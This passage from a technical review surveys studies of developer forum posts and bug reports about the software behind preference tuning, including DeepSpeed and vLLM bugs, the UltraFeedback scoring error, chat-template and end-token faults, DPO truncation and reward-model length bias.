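To check whether their categories held beyond one company's forum, Chen and colleagues also read 356 GitHub issues from projects connected with Meta's Llama, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. The issues fit categories already in the forum list. Questions and complaints about APIs were about twice as common on GitHub as on the forum (44.7% against 22.9%), but preference tuning was not a category there either. The projects came from the model makers' own accounts, so the sample did not include the trackers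 of TRL or OpenRLHF.

*Developer Challenges on Large Language Models* (Alam, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) used BERTopic to sort 26,474 posts from the same OpenAI forum. Its topic for fine-tuning and datasets has 737 posts, or 2.8%, less than half the share that Chen and colleagues found by reading. The two shares have different bases because Chen and colleagues set aside irrelevant posts and could put one post in several categories, while the topic model gave each post a single topic. Even so, the gap shows how uncertain estimates of a small topic's size can be, and preference tuning would be a small part of the fine-tuning topic.

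Alam and colleagues also analysed 8,593 Stack Overflow posts from before mid-September 2024. They selected posts using about fifty tags, including "fine-tuning" and "peft" (parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights), but none for RLHF, DPO or TRL. The collection could therefore include a question about DPO only if its author had given it one of the listed tags.

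Training with software frameworks, the topic closest to preference tuning, has 440 posts. Many are about BERT, a 2018 model that developers mostly use to classify text. Posters ask how to add a special token to the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), how padding works, and how to read the output of a model's inner layers. In a sample of 206 of these posts, 57% were questions about how to do something and 17% were questions about why something had happened.

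Some of this also applies to preference tuning, which uses the same software. A developer who misunderstands padding can make the same mistake when fitting a reward model. But the posts don't show how often that happens, and they contain no evidence about mistakes that can only occur in preference tuning, such as swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

These training questions were the easiest of the nine Stack Overflow topics to get answered, with 63% lacking an accepted answer and a median wait of 14 hours. In the topic on Llama models and GPUs, which also includes some failed fine-tuning runs, the figures were 85% and 56 hours. The newer models may be harder to work with. Many of the BERT questions also probably date from years when Stack Overflow had more people to answer them.

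"Reward" is a main keyword of only one topic, which has little to do with language models. Its 606 posts are about OpenAI Gym, a toolkit of games and simulations for training reinforcement-learning agents. The dataset probably includes them because the researchers added the tag "openai" by hand. Searching this dataset for reward problems would therefore mostly return questions about installing Atari games.

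Preference-tuning questions could also be in the largest Stack Overflow topic, "LLM Ecosystem and Challenges", which holds 4,344 posts, just over half the total. Alam and colleagues explain that this topic has the label −1, which BERTopic gives to outliers. Posts on a rare subject are especially likely to end up there, because there are too few of them to form their own cluster.

*An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with the earlier OpenAI forum study, used tags to collect 5,101 posts up to 22 January 2025. The researchers removed by hand the posts that were not about OpenAI's service, which left 2,874. The discarded posts included questions about tuning open models on the poster's own hardware. Most questions about DPO or reward models would have been in that group, since TRL and similar libraries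 work on open models.

Fine-tuning accounts for 8.4% of the remaining posts, or about 240. Many are about formatting the training file or commands that don't work. Others are about runs that finish but produce the wrong behaviour. One poster's tuned model could no longer call tools. Another poster had tuned a model to sort text into a fixed set of classes, but it sometimes produced classes outside the set. Several posters wanted a model to answer only from their own training examples, which fine-tuning can't guarantee because the model keeps much of what it learned before.

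The most relevant reports in the study are about working out why a finished model behaves badly, which developers who use preference tuning also have to do. These reports concern supervised fine-tuning, however. Of the fine-tuning questions, 79.3% had no accepted answer, and the median wait for the rest was 36.3 hours, against 5.6 hours for questions about the chat service. The fine-tuning median is based on only about 50 answers.

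### Hugging Face and Reddit

People who download open models can train them however they like, so Hugging Face should be a better place to find discussion of preference tuning. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the discussion pages of 38 popular models there. They sampled 662 of 3,630 usable threads, half about text models and half about models that also handle images, sound or video. Two people labelled the sample, and a thread could have several labels. The collection runs to at least October 2025, when one of the models, DeepSeek-OCR, came out, so this is the only one of these question studies with much evidence about the period after January 2025.

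The most common label is access permission, with 85 threads, mainly because Meta requires people to apply before they download its Llama models. Fine-tuning has 49. In about a fifth of the fine-tuning threads, people ask how to fine-tune a model at all, and in others they ask how to teach a model Korean or improve its reading of handwriting. People mention LoRA or QLoRA, methods that save memory by training a small set of added weights, 13 times. Only two threads are about the loss behaving strangely during training.

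None of the 58 labels is for preference tuning or rewards, though some of the 49 fine-tuning threads could be about DPO, because the label doesn't separate the methods. The choice of pages also matters, because Liu and colleagues took models with many downloads or likes and at least 50 discussion threads, and visitors to those pages mostly want to run the model. Someone whose DPO run has failed is more likely to suspect the training library than the model they started from, and so is less likely to post on that model's page.

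Reddit's r/LocalLLaMA is a large community of people who run and adapt open models on their own machines. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written there between March 2023 and January 2025. They used BERTopic to produce 56 topics and chose 23 that bore on their questions about openness and the use of open models. They then read the most-discussed posts, giving the sample size as 134 in one place and 124 in another. A single researcher coded the sample.

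When the paper appeared in June 2026, the newest posts in its data were about 17 months old. The researchers describe how members build on each other's work, and did not set out to count training failures. In one case, a member released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, so others donated computing power and trained three more sizes. Members also shared compressed models without measuring how much compression had reduced their quality, and others helped test them.

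One discussion comes close to preference tuning. Members noted that OpenAI learns what people want from the huge number of conversations on ChatGPT, and that developers of open models have nothing comparable. One member called for better ways to collect feedback from real use. The complaint is about a shortage of preference data, a problem developers face before training begins.

Lee and colleagues' sample had little chance of including requests for help with a failed run, because they picked posts by number of comments. The posts they read had 119 comments on average, and arguments about licences attract that many much more easily than a question about why a reward has stopped rising.

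### Why preference tuning is nearly absent

The table shows the category closest to preference tuning in each study that counted one. Preference tuning can account for only part of each share, though the researchers may have placed some posts about it in an unrelated or catch-all category.

| Study | Venue | Latest posts | Posts sorted | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | OpenAI forum | June 2024 | 2,364 | Fine-tuning GPT models | 6.7% of challenges |
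| Alam and colleagues | OpenAI forum | 2024 | 26,474 | Fine-tuning and datasets | 2.8% |
| Alam and colleagues | Stack Overflow | September 2024 | 8,593 | Training with frameworks | 5.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Stack Overflow | January 2025 | 2,874 | Fine-tuning API | 8.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Hugging Face model pages | October 2025 or later | 662 | Fine-tuning | 7.4% |

One explanation is that few people do preference tuning, which is almost certainly true relative to the number who build applications. Most developers can get what they need by writing a better prompt, and those who do train a model usually begin with example answers. Preference tuning is a further step that needs its own data, so probably even fewer developers try it.

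The other explanation is that people ask elsewhere, and the issue trackers support it. OpenRLHF's tracker alone had roughly 700 issues by September 2025, nearly three times the number of reports in the whole fine-tuning category of the Stack Overflow study of OpenAI's service. Not all of those issues concern preferences, but a library built for RLHF would hardly collect so many if almost nobody were attempting RLHF.

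Developers have good reason to prefer a tracker, because the maintainers read it and know the code. Many questions have also moved to chatbots, which leave no public record. Chen and colleagues found that Stack Overflow posts about OpenAI's service fell from 1,456 in 2023 to 1,208 in 2024, although use of the models was growing. They suggest that posts fell because developers were getting answers from AI tools and because some users were angry about Stack Overflow's partnership with OpenAI.

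Both explanations are probably right but incomplete. The researchers' choices also excluded much of what they might have found, because they searched without the relevant tags, discarded questions about training open models, or looked at pages where people go to download a model. Timing mattered too, because apart from the Hugging Face threads, the newest posts date from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and interest in reinforcement learning for language models surged.

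The small number of forum questions is therefore weak evidence that preference tuning causes little trouble. A better test would be to search the full Stack Overflow archive and the Hugging Face forums for DPO, RLHF, reward models and TRL, read the matches, and compare their number with questions about supervised fine-tuning from the same months. That would show how common the questions are, but it would miss developers who never post, and the reinforcement-learning survey suggests there could be many.

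## What studies of bug reports found in the training software

Forum posts contain little about preference tuning, but researchers have published at least seven large studies of bug reports and fixes for the software it runs on. None of the studies samples TRL, OpenRLHF or verl, which contain the code for preference losses and reward models. They mostly cover the software these libraries depend on, such as code for distributed training, model definitions and text generation. Apart from a few bugs that appeared in RLHF runs, their findings concern software that preference tuning shares with SFT and RLVR.

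### Fixed bugs in distributed training

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* gives the most detail on the layer that splits a model across GPUs. It covers 308 bugs, each with a closed issue labeled "bug" and a merged fix. Of these, 168 came from DeepSpeed, 131 from Colossal-AI, a similar library, and only nine from Megatron-LM, so the results show very little about Megatron-LM.

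Crashes were the most common symptom, followed by incorrect functionality, where the program runs but gives a wrong result, and then build failures. Hangs were the rarest and occurred only during training. The main causes were API misuse, incorrect implementation, configuration errors and missing checks, such as not testing whether an input is empty.

Some bugs occur only because several devices share the work. A tensor (an array of numbers) may end up on the wrong device, or one process may delete data that another still needs. In one Colossal-AI bug, a machine failed but the command line still showed it as running normally.

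The Microsoft paper *An Empirical Study of Issues in Large Language Model Training Systems* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 issues and the commits that fixed them. The issues came from DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Transformers, the Hugging Face library of model code that TRL builds on. API misuse caused 19.67% of them, configuration errors 18.33% and general coding errors 16.33%. Errors in concurrency and tensor handling during parallel training were especially hard to diagnose, and existing tests often missed them. Both studies found that API misuse and configuration errors were common causes, but both samples include fixed DeepSpeed issues, so some bugs are probably in both.

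A few of the 308 bugs interrupted preference tuning. In one, DeepSpeed's code for accumulating gradients lacked an attribute called `grad_accum`, which crashed OpenRLHF users' Llama training runs. One developer called it "a serious bug" and another asked for a workaround. The fault had no reported link to rewards or preferences, so other training that used the same routine could presumably have crashed too. In another DeepSpeed issue, mismatched tensors stopped an RLHF run that was using LoRA.

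Three of the Colossal-AI examples also seem to come from RLHF code, although the paper doesn't label them that way. The script `train_prompts.sh`, which runs the reinforcement-learning stage, failed on a single GPU. The model class `OPTActor` ("actor" is a common name for the model that reinforcement learning trains) didn't load its pretrained weights properly. In the third example, the data loader kept serving the same prompts. This bug is the most worrying because it caused no crash, and a user watching the reward might even have seen it rise as the model trained on the repeated prompts.

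Two DeepSpeed bugs weren't specific to preference tuning but could do particular harm there. One applied the learning-rate schedule after the optimizer's update, so the optimizer still used a default rate such as 0.001, which is far too high for DPO. The other prevented users of DeepSpeed's most memory-saving mode from loading a model without an optimizer, even if they only wanted to run it. Reference models and separately trained reward models don't need an optimizer during tuning because their weights stay fixed.

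Most fixes were small. Developers changed ten lines or fewer in 48% of them and more than 50 lines in about 20%. About 6% of the issues stayed open for over a month and drew more than ten comments. The largest fix described took nearly five months and changed 1,775 lines, because Colossal-AI's developers had to rework a basic data type.

The size of a fix doesn't show how long it took to find the cause. In one case, DeepSpeed users saw warnings from a feature they had switched off, and the person who reported it suspected the warning code. The cause was a mix-up between two 16-bit number formats when GPUs exchanged data, which produced infinite gradients. Another bug appeared only when someone trained a large model on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs with 1,024 gigabytes of system memory, and a user with less hardware couldn't reproduce it. Nearly every cause could produce any of the four most common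 symptoms, so the symptom alone was a poor guide to the cause.

### Bugs that the tests missed

In *The Foundation Cracks*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for bugs in code changes instead of issues, because developers sometimes fix bugs that nobody has reported. They searched 6,204 commits made to Transformers and vLLM in 2024 for words such as "fix" and "error", then checked the matches by hand. This left 230 fixes in Transformers and 83 in vLLM.

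Crashes made up 54% of the 313 bugs and incorrect functionality 38%. The most common cause was API misuse (36%), followed by incorrect implementation of an algorithm (30%). API misuse caused the most crashes, and algorithm errors caused the most wrong results.

The researchers also reviewed 7,748 tests in the two libraries. Only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs had made a test fail when developers introduced them. This figure understates how often the tests catch bugs, because the sample leaves out any bug caught before a change was merged, which never needed a later fix.

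To find out how they got through, Jiang and colleagues ran the tests against 139 of the Transformers bugs:

- 45 bugs were in functions that no test ran.
- 58 were in functions that the tests ran, but not under the conditions that triggered the bug. For example, the tests for one model always switched caching off, so they missed a bug that appeared with caching on.
- 36 were in code that the tests did run, but the tests didn't check for the wrong result.

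The last group is the closest to the silent faults in tuning runs.

About a fifth of vLLM's tests compare two implementations or settings, often checking vLLM's output against that of Transformers. Jiang and colleagues warn that vLLM could therefore inherit an error from Transformers without failing a test. In reinforcement learning, the trainer may use Transformers code while vLLM generates the rollouts. If both contain the same error, comparing their probabilities won't reveal it.

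### Failures that users report, fixed or not

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied people who download models and run or fine-tune them. They collected 5,302 issues from the official repositories of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models and kept 705 that clearly described a failure, whether or not it had been fixed. Nearly two thirds of those (449) concern Qwen.

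Crashes were again the most common symptom, at 61%, followed by incorrect functionality at 34%. The causes look different from those in the samples of fixed bugs. About 45% of the failures came from the user's environment, most often from incompatible library versions, and another quarter came from mistakes in configuration or use. Only 14% came from defects in the software itself. When a user has installed the wrong version of a library, the maintainers may have no code to change, so a study that includes only bugs with merged fixes will miss many of these problems.

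Fine-tuning accounts for 150 of the reports. Most describe crashes, usually caused by user configuration errors such as wrong DeepSpeed or FSDP settings. One Llama 3 job made no progress for over five hours because of an outdated Transformers version. In 13 reports, training ran but didn't converge properly. The fine-tuning category doesn't separate preference tuning from SFT.

Yu and colleagues traced 51 failures in fine-tuning and ordinary use to defects in the tokenizer and related text processing. Of these, 37 involved control tokens, such as the markers that a chat template adds. Forty-one of the 51 failures produced wrong output, and the other 10 were crashes. Preference tuning can run into the same faults because it uses the same templates.

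Wrong output also made up a larger share of the reports for newer models. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3 it rose from 14% to 29%, while crashes fell from 81% to 62%. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that the software is maturing. But the total number of reports fell by 68%, so there were about a third fewer reports of wrong output, and their share rose because crash reports fell faster.

### Wrong output from generation engines

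*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 929 bugs in five generation engines. The researchers sampled closed issues labelled "bug", without requiring a merged fix, and removed those that weren't faults in the engine. Of the 929 bugs, 290 came from vLLM and the rest from DeepSpeed's inference code, llama.cpp, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM.

Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms and unexpected output 13%. The main causes were faulty functions within the engine (41%), incompatible environments (29%) and configuration (23%). In 102 cases the generated text itself was wrong:

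- 37 had garbled characters.
- 20 made no sense.
- 17 differed between engines or settings even with randomness switched off.
- 15 were too short, or too long because they never stopped.
- 13 repeated the same text.

Someone chatting with a model may notice an answer like this and report it. In reinforcement learning, usually nobody reads the rollouts before training, so if the engine is faulty, the model can end up training on answers it would not have given with a working engine. In RLHF, the reward model's scores are least reliable on such strange text. In RLVR, the model may be penalised for the engine's mistake. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids this problem, unless the developer used a faulty engine to generate the answer pairs.

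Some reinforcement-learning setups update the model using the probability of each token it produced, so the engine may also have to return those probabilities. In one vLLM bug, the engine didn't return them when users requested them. Another vLLM bug, in the code that handles token positions, changed the tokens the model generated. None of these reports is specifically about training, so they show what can go wrong in the engine but not how often such bugs have ruined a training run.

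In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an inference engine reports no error but its output gets worse. They found 90 such cases by searching the vLLM and SGLang trackers for bug reports with words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", and analysed the 70 that were closed. The most common symptom (43.8%) was a lower score on a standard benchmark even though the answers looked reasonable, which is harder to spot than obvious nonsense.

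In one case, vLLM applied a restricted form of attention to every layer of Gemma 3, when only some layers should have used it. The model's accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. Gu and colleagues show the effect on a word problem about a sandwich order. With the standard Transformers code, the model gave a total of \$29, but with vLLM it added up the food cost wrongly and gave \$100. The vLLM answer was fluent and followed the same steps, so a reward model that scored mainly on style might have rated it highly.

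The causes were spread across the whole engine:

- 30.6% were in the engine's general code.
- 25.5% were in its version of the model.
- 24.5% were in the low-level routines that run on the GPU.
- 19.4% were purely a matter of numerical precision.

These percentages fit a total of 98 rather than 70, so some issues probably had more than one cause. In about half the cases, developers compared the engine with another implementation to find the fault.

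Gu and colleagues built a tool, Ekka, to automate this comparison. It runs the same prompts through the suspect engine and a trusted implementation, usually Transformers. A language model works out which parts of the two programs correspond and writes code to line up their intermediate results. Ekka then calculates an error ratio for each pair of parts:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert_2}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

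$X_T$ is the output of a part of the suspect engine, $X_R$ is the output of the matching part of the trusted program at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is the trusted output at full precision. The bars denote the size of a difference, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The denominator measures ordinary rounding error, so a ratio near 1 means that the engine's error is no larger than rounding would explain.

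In tests, nearly all the correct parts had ratios below 1.41, while the faulty parts had ratios from 3.13 to about 1,094. Ekka uses a threshold of 1.5. Because an error carries over into later calculations, Ekka looks for the first part after which the ratio stays high.

On 17 known errors, Ekka listed the faulty part among its top three suspects 80% of the time on the first attempt, at an average cost of about \$30. It also diagnosed four open issues, one of which is also among the 17 errors, and the developers confirmed all four diagnoses. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a newer model might do better.

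The researchers' original sample had 36 errors in the model code and GPU routines, but the 80% applies only to those they could reproduce. They left out 24, often because the model was too large or needed special hardware. Ekka is also poorly suited to concurrency bugs, which may not appear in the same way twice.

Gu and colleagues designed Ekka for engines that serve users, but the idea would also suit reinforcement learning. Before starting a long run, developers could make sure that the trainer and the engine hold the same weights, then compare their versions of the model part by part.

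### What users need and what developers fix first

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks*, combined a much larger set of reports with interviews. They gathered 38,742 open and closed reports from January 2023 to April 2025, covering PyTorch, TensorFlow, MindSpore and eight language-model toolkits, including DeepSpeed and vLLM. Seven volunteers sorted the reports using summaries written by ChatGPT, and read the full report when a summary wasn't enough. Two thirds were bugs and nearly a third were requests for features or improvements. Only 1.4% were questions, so trackers and forums attract different kinds of post.

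The researchers then interviewed 11 users and eight framework developers for 30 to 40 minutes each. Two of the users were professional engineers and nine were computer science students. Both groups complained about failures that give no warning, confusing combinations of settings, poor documentation and a lack of useful logs.

Users and developers disagreed about what to fix first. Users wanted to see what a run was doing, know which settings work together and have examples of normal behaviour for comparison. Many said they lost the most time to unexpected behaviour and confusion about training strategies. Developers also ranked unexpected behaviour as critical, but considered confusion about strategies less serious. They prioritised low-level reliability, support for different hardware and new functions, and acknowledged that logging, debugging tools and documentation often have to wait.

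Confusion about training strategies became a category only with the interviews, after the volunteers had gone through all the reports without creating one for it. The category covers problems such as a loss that stops falling when someone combines LoRA with a memory-saving mode, or a setup that stops working after an upgrade. Users may not report such problems because they can't tell whether the software or their own choices are at fault.

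One developer described a DeepSpeed run that looked normal even though its loss stayed at exactly zero. On some GPUs, a check for numbers too large to represent had failed, which suppressed the gradients. The user first suspected the model or the data. "A framework should never make training look healthy when learning isn't actually happening," the developer said. In DPO, a loss of zero from the start would be a clear warning, because the loss should start near 0.693.

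The interviews cover few people and don't address preference tuning separately, but they help explain why silent faults persist. Users consider tools that would expose these faults a high priority, but the tools are often delayed by other work.

### How the classifications compare

| Study | Sample | Term for wrong results without a crash | Largest causes or bug themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* | 308 bugs with merged fixes | Incorrect functionality | API misuse, incorrect implementation, configuration error, missing precondition |
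| Gao and colleagues | 300 issues with fixes | Unexpected behavior | API misuse 20%, configuration error 18%, general code error 16% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 313 bug-fixing commits | Incorrect functionality | API misuse 36%, incorrect algorithm 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | 705 user reports, fixed or not | Incorrect functionality | Environment 45%, user configuration and usage 26% |
| Liu and colleagues | 929 closed engine bugs | Mainly unexpected output | Functionality 41%, environment 29%, configuration 23% |
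| Gu and colleagues | 70 closed engine issues | Silent error | Engine code 31%, model code 26%, GPU routines 24% |
| Mu and colleagues | 25,709 bug reports, open or closed | None (sorted by theme) | Code quality, logging and testing 20%, environment 18%, training and inference control 17% |

Crashes are the most common failure in every sample that counts them; one sample deliberately excludes them. Configuration problems and incompatible versions also recur throughout, although studies use several names for incompatible versions, including "environment fault", "dependency issue" and "API incompatibility". Their share depends heavily on how researchers chose the reports. In Jiang and colleagues' sample of fixes, the categories for incompatibility and dependencies add up to about 15%, while environment problems make up 45% of Yu and colleagues' user reports.

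Wrong results without a crash make up 38% of the bugs in Jiang and colleagues' sample and 34% in Yu and colleagues'. The figure is 13% in the study of five engines, which has separate categories for features that don't work and for what it calls silent errors. Those three categories together make up 26%. The study's "silent error" category is much narrower than Ekka's, with only 12 hidden faults. Most of the errors in the Ekka study would count there as unexpected output.

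"API misuse" means different things in different studies. In the framework studies, it usually means that the library's own developers called a function wrongly. The closest category in Yu and colleagues' study covers mistakes by users. Jiang and colleagues also include missing checks, which the study of 308 bugs counts separately. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly, though API misuse may well be common everywhere.

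The samples also overlap, with DeepSpeed and vLLM each appearing in four of the seven studies. The studies agree partly because they examined the same software, and their agreement can't show that TRL's preference-training code fails in the same way.

Samples of fixed bugs are good evidence about causes, because the code change shows what the developers had to repair. It also shows where the fault was and how much code the repair took. These samples don't measure how often users run into a problem, since one fix may resolve hundreds of complaints or none. Unsolved problems may also have different causes from fixed ones. Most importantly, the samples leave out bugs that nobody noticed, and faults like the DeepSpeed optimizer bug produce no error message for users to report.

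## Reported failures in preference data, reward models and DPO

Individual threads describe some failures that the studies of fixed bugs leave out, including faults in the data and runs that finish normally but make the model worse. A single thread can show that a failure exists, and often how it works, but not how common it is. Many of the clearest reports are about SFT, which uses much of the same code as preference tuning to format, pad and truncate text.

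### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a large public dataset of AI judgements that Lambert credits with helping to start the DPO era. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer before scoring it, and also judged answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers who use such data for DPO take a high-scoring answer as "chosen" and a lower-scoring one as "rejected".

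Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found an error in the UltraFeedback dataset's scores by reading examples. dvilasuero writes in *Update README.md* that they sorted the data by the chosen answer's score and noticed that some answers at the top were bad. GPT-4 had criticised these answers harshly, yet most had the highest score, 10. dvsrepo (2023) reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that answers with a score of 1 or less had ended up with scores such as 10, 8 or 7.5. Multiplying the low scores by ten would produce these values, but dvsrepo didn't identify the cause.

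A colleague then used a sentiment classifier to label the critiques positive or negative. About 1,800 of the answers with a score of 10 had critiques labeled negative. That is about 3% of all prompts, but nearly a fifth of the 9,964 prompts whose best answer scored 9 or more. The count is rough because the classifier made mistakes. For example, it gave a 99% probability of being positive to a critique that began "Your response didn't follow the instruction".

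This is a failure of preference tuning itself. DPO on such a pair trains the model to favour a very bad answer, and the loss can fall as usual. A reward model fitted to the same scores would learn the same mistake.

Argilla's staff avoided the error by ignoring the overall score and averaging the separate ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the cases. They used the new pairs and the recipe of an existing model, Zephyr-7B-beta, to train Notus, which beat Zephyr on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The error affected only about 2,000 examples, so most of the changes must come from the different way of scoring, and Notus's better score doesn't show how much harm the error did.

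The staff reported the bug to the dataset's makers. Argilla's own issue was still open in a 2025 copy, but it tracked Argilla's clean-up, so it doesn't show whether the makers corrected the original dataset.

Correct scores wouldn't settle every label either. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper on the same dataset, argues that a single verdict hides a choice between values. When the more helpful answer is also the less safe one, the label has to favour helpfulness or safety.

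### Wrong templates and doubled start tokens

Some template errors come with the model. Microsoft released Phi-4 with a bug in its tokenizer and a small one in its chat template. Willison (2025) reports in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had seen stray end-of-turn markers in the model's output. Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, found both bugs and published corrected files.

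In other cases, the chat template and the tokenizer both add a start-of-sequence token, so a conversation begins with two. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2024), Daniel Han described Llama 3 models that had trained on examples with two start tokens but received prompts with only one when people used them, which made the models less accurate. Mistral and Gemma models had the same problem. The remedy is to let only one component add the token, and Unsloth removes the duplicate automatically.

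The mismatch can also arise after training. Some users get good answers in Unsloth, then gibberish, repetition or endless text when they move the model to another program such as Ollama or vLLM. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQs*, Unsloth gives an incorrect chat template as the most common cause. It also advises users to check whether the other program adds an unnecessary start token or omits a necessary one.

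None of these reports is specific to preference tuning. In DPO, the chosen and rejected answers would normally have the same faulty markup, so the loss could still start at its normal value and fall. A more reliable check than the loss is to print a few complete training examples and compare them with the prompts the finished model receives.

### Models that never learn to stop

A model normally learns from examples to end its answer with an end-of-text token, but sometimes the examples don't contain one. In the TRL issue *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn reported that some models didn't learn to stop during SFT because the trainer may not add the token to the text. The issue is closed. The usual remedy is to add the token while preparing the data.

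In other cases the end token is in the data but doesn't count towards the loss. Many tokenizers have no padding token, so developers use the end token for padding as well. The code that assembles a batch gives padding the label −100, which makes the loss function skip it. If the code recognises padding only by its token number, it gives the real end token the same label. The user in *Data collator removing eos token* had this problem with a standard component of the Transformers library and asked how to keep one end token in the loss. Developers can avoid the problem by adding a separate padding token or masking by position.

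This may also explain a January 2025 report in Chinese, *使用不带 thinking 的数据集微调时无法正常生成* ("Cannot generate normally after fine-tuning on a dataset without thinking"). The user had tuned a small DeepSeek reasoning model with TRL's SFT trainer. The tuned model repeated a short passage, then produced garbled text without stopping. The user had confirmed that the end token was in the tokenized data, but would also have needed to check the token's label. Another possible cause is that the training answers contained no reasoning, which this model normally writes first.

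Reusing the end token as padding doesn't always cause harm. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 noted that a published training recipe masked the end tokens this way, yet the SFT and DPO models seemed to end their turns properly. Masking removes a training signal but doesn't train the model to continue, so a model that already stops reliably may keep doing so.

TRL's DPO trainer also pads with the end token when the tokenizer has no padding token, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. But the code discussed in a 2026 pull request uses the answer's length to mark which tokens belong to it, so an end token in the answer still counts. With code like this, the masking fault is mainly an SFT problem that preference tuning inherits from its starting model.

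In June 2024, a user similarly complained on LLaMA-Factory's tracker that a Qwen2 checkpoint wouldn't stop generating. The issue was labelled "pending", as were 24 of the 25 newest open issues. Users had filed all 25 within a week, so the label is weak evidence of whether they eventually got help. One of the 25 titles mentions PPO, and none mentions DPO or reward models.

### Prompt tokens in the loss

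SFT code doesn't always mask the prompt. A reply in *MedGemma finetuning* says that TRL's SFT trainer trains on both the prompt and the answer by default, and that this is a standard approach. Developers who want to train only on answers can split each example into a prompt and a completion.

The opposite mistake is to mask everything. Unsloth has a function that finds the answers by looking for the markers around each speaker's turn. If a user gives it Llama's markers for a Gemma model, it finds no answers and masks every token with the label −100, so the training loss is zero. Unsloth recommends supplying the model's own markers.

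In DPO, counting the prompt matters less than one might expect. The log-probability of the whole text splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(x,y) = \log \pi(x) + \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

Both answers follow the same prompt, so the prompt's log-probability, $\log \pi(x)$, cancels when the loss subtracts one answer's log-probability from the other's. The term remains in versions of DPO that divide by the length of the text or add an SFT loss.

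### Truncation that removes the difference

TRL's DPO trainer cuts every sequence to 1,024 tokens by default, and the limit includes the prompt. With a 900-token prompt and two 300-token answers, only the first 124 tokens of each answer remain. If the answers are solutions to a math problem that differ only in the last line, the truncated answers are identical, so the loss for that pair stays at 0.693 and its gradient is zero. If this happened to a fifth of the pairs, the average loss couldn't fall below 0.139, however well the model learned the rest.

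TRL also had a setting called `keep_end`, which cut from the beginning instead. In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, jdebaer traced a fault in TRL 0.16.0 to code that padded the sequences in a batch to equal length before keeping the last 1,024 positions. If one sequence has 1,500 tokens and another has 400, the shorter one gets 1,100 padding tokens at the end, and the cut removes all its real text. An average over no tokens is undefined, so the log may show "NaN" (not a number). If the missing text was the chosen answer, the pair would only train the model to avoid the rejected one.

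In March 2026, albertvillanova (2026), in *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, proposed removing the choice and always cutting from the end. Another developer, qgallouedec, compared what other libraries do:

| Library | Treatment of long examples |
|---|---|
| torchtune | cuts the end by default, but can cut the beginning |
| OpenRLHF | relies on the tokenizer's truncation, then forces the last token to be an end token |
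| LLaMA-Factory | mostly keeps the beginning |
| Axolotl | drops DPO pairs that are too long |
| Unsloth | mostly uses TRL's behaviour |

OpenRLHF's approach gives every sequence an end token, so even cut-off answers are marked as complete. Training on many such answers could teach a model to stop mid-sentence.

The developers closed the proposal without merging it because they wanted to keep the setting for a possible future option to drop long examples. Hugging Face now lists `keep_end` as deprecated and says that cutting the end is the only supported choice. Users can avoid the problem by raising the limit, or by counting tokens before training and removing pairs that the cut would leave empty or identical.

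### Reward models that learn length

Reward models can be affected by the same template and truncation errors. The code must also read the score at the right token. If the end token is also used for padding, code that looks for the first padding token may stop at the end of an earlier turn. It would then score only part of the conversation, without raising an error.

A reward model can learn a shortcut even when the code is correct. If the longer answer wins in 60% of the pairs, a reward model that scores answers only by length could predict 60% of the choices, and its loss could fall from 0.693 to 0.673. Reinforcement learning against that model would make answers longer whether or not they improved. Developers can detect the problem by measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the shorter answer won, because a model that always prefers the longer answer gets all of those wrong. Balancing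 the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the data makes length much less useful for predicting which answer won.

DPO has a related weakness because it sums log-probabilities over the tokens in an answer. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, a 400-token answer gains 4 and a 100-token answer gains only 1. The evidence for this length bias comes mainly from research on new loss functions, not from bug reports. TRL includes one of these losses, `sigmoid_norm`, which divides the sum by the number of tokens. Liquid AI used length-normalised DPO for its LFM2 models in November 2025, according to Lambert.

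### A DPO loss stuck at 0.693

A tutorial by walkinglabs includes a log in which DPO's loss has fallen from the usual starting value of 0.693 to 0.599 at step 15 and 0.210 at step 45. Over the same period, the share of pairs in which the model favours the chosen answer more strongly than the reference model does rises from 72% to 92%.

If the loss stays near 0.693, the model isn't learning to separate the answers. The number alone doesn't show why, but the formula and the library's settings suggest several causes:

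| Possible cause | Why the loss stays near 0.693 | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too low | the weights hardly change | the rate in the log; TRL's default is 0.000001 |
| Frozen adapter | the software doesn't update the added weights | the number of trainable parameters |
| Low-precision weights | rounding removes small updates | whether the weights change after a step |
| Trained model also serves as the reference | both change together, so their ratio stays at 1 | whether the software holds separate reference weights or stored probabilities |
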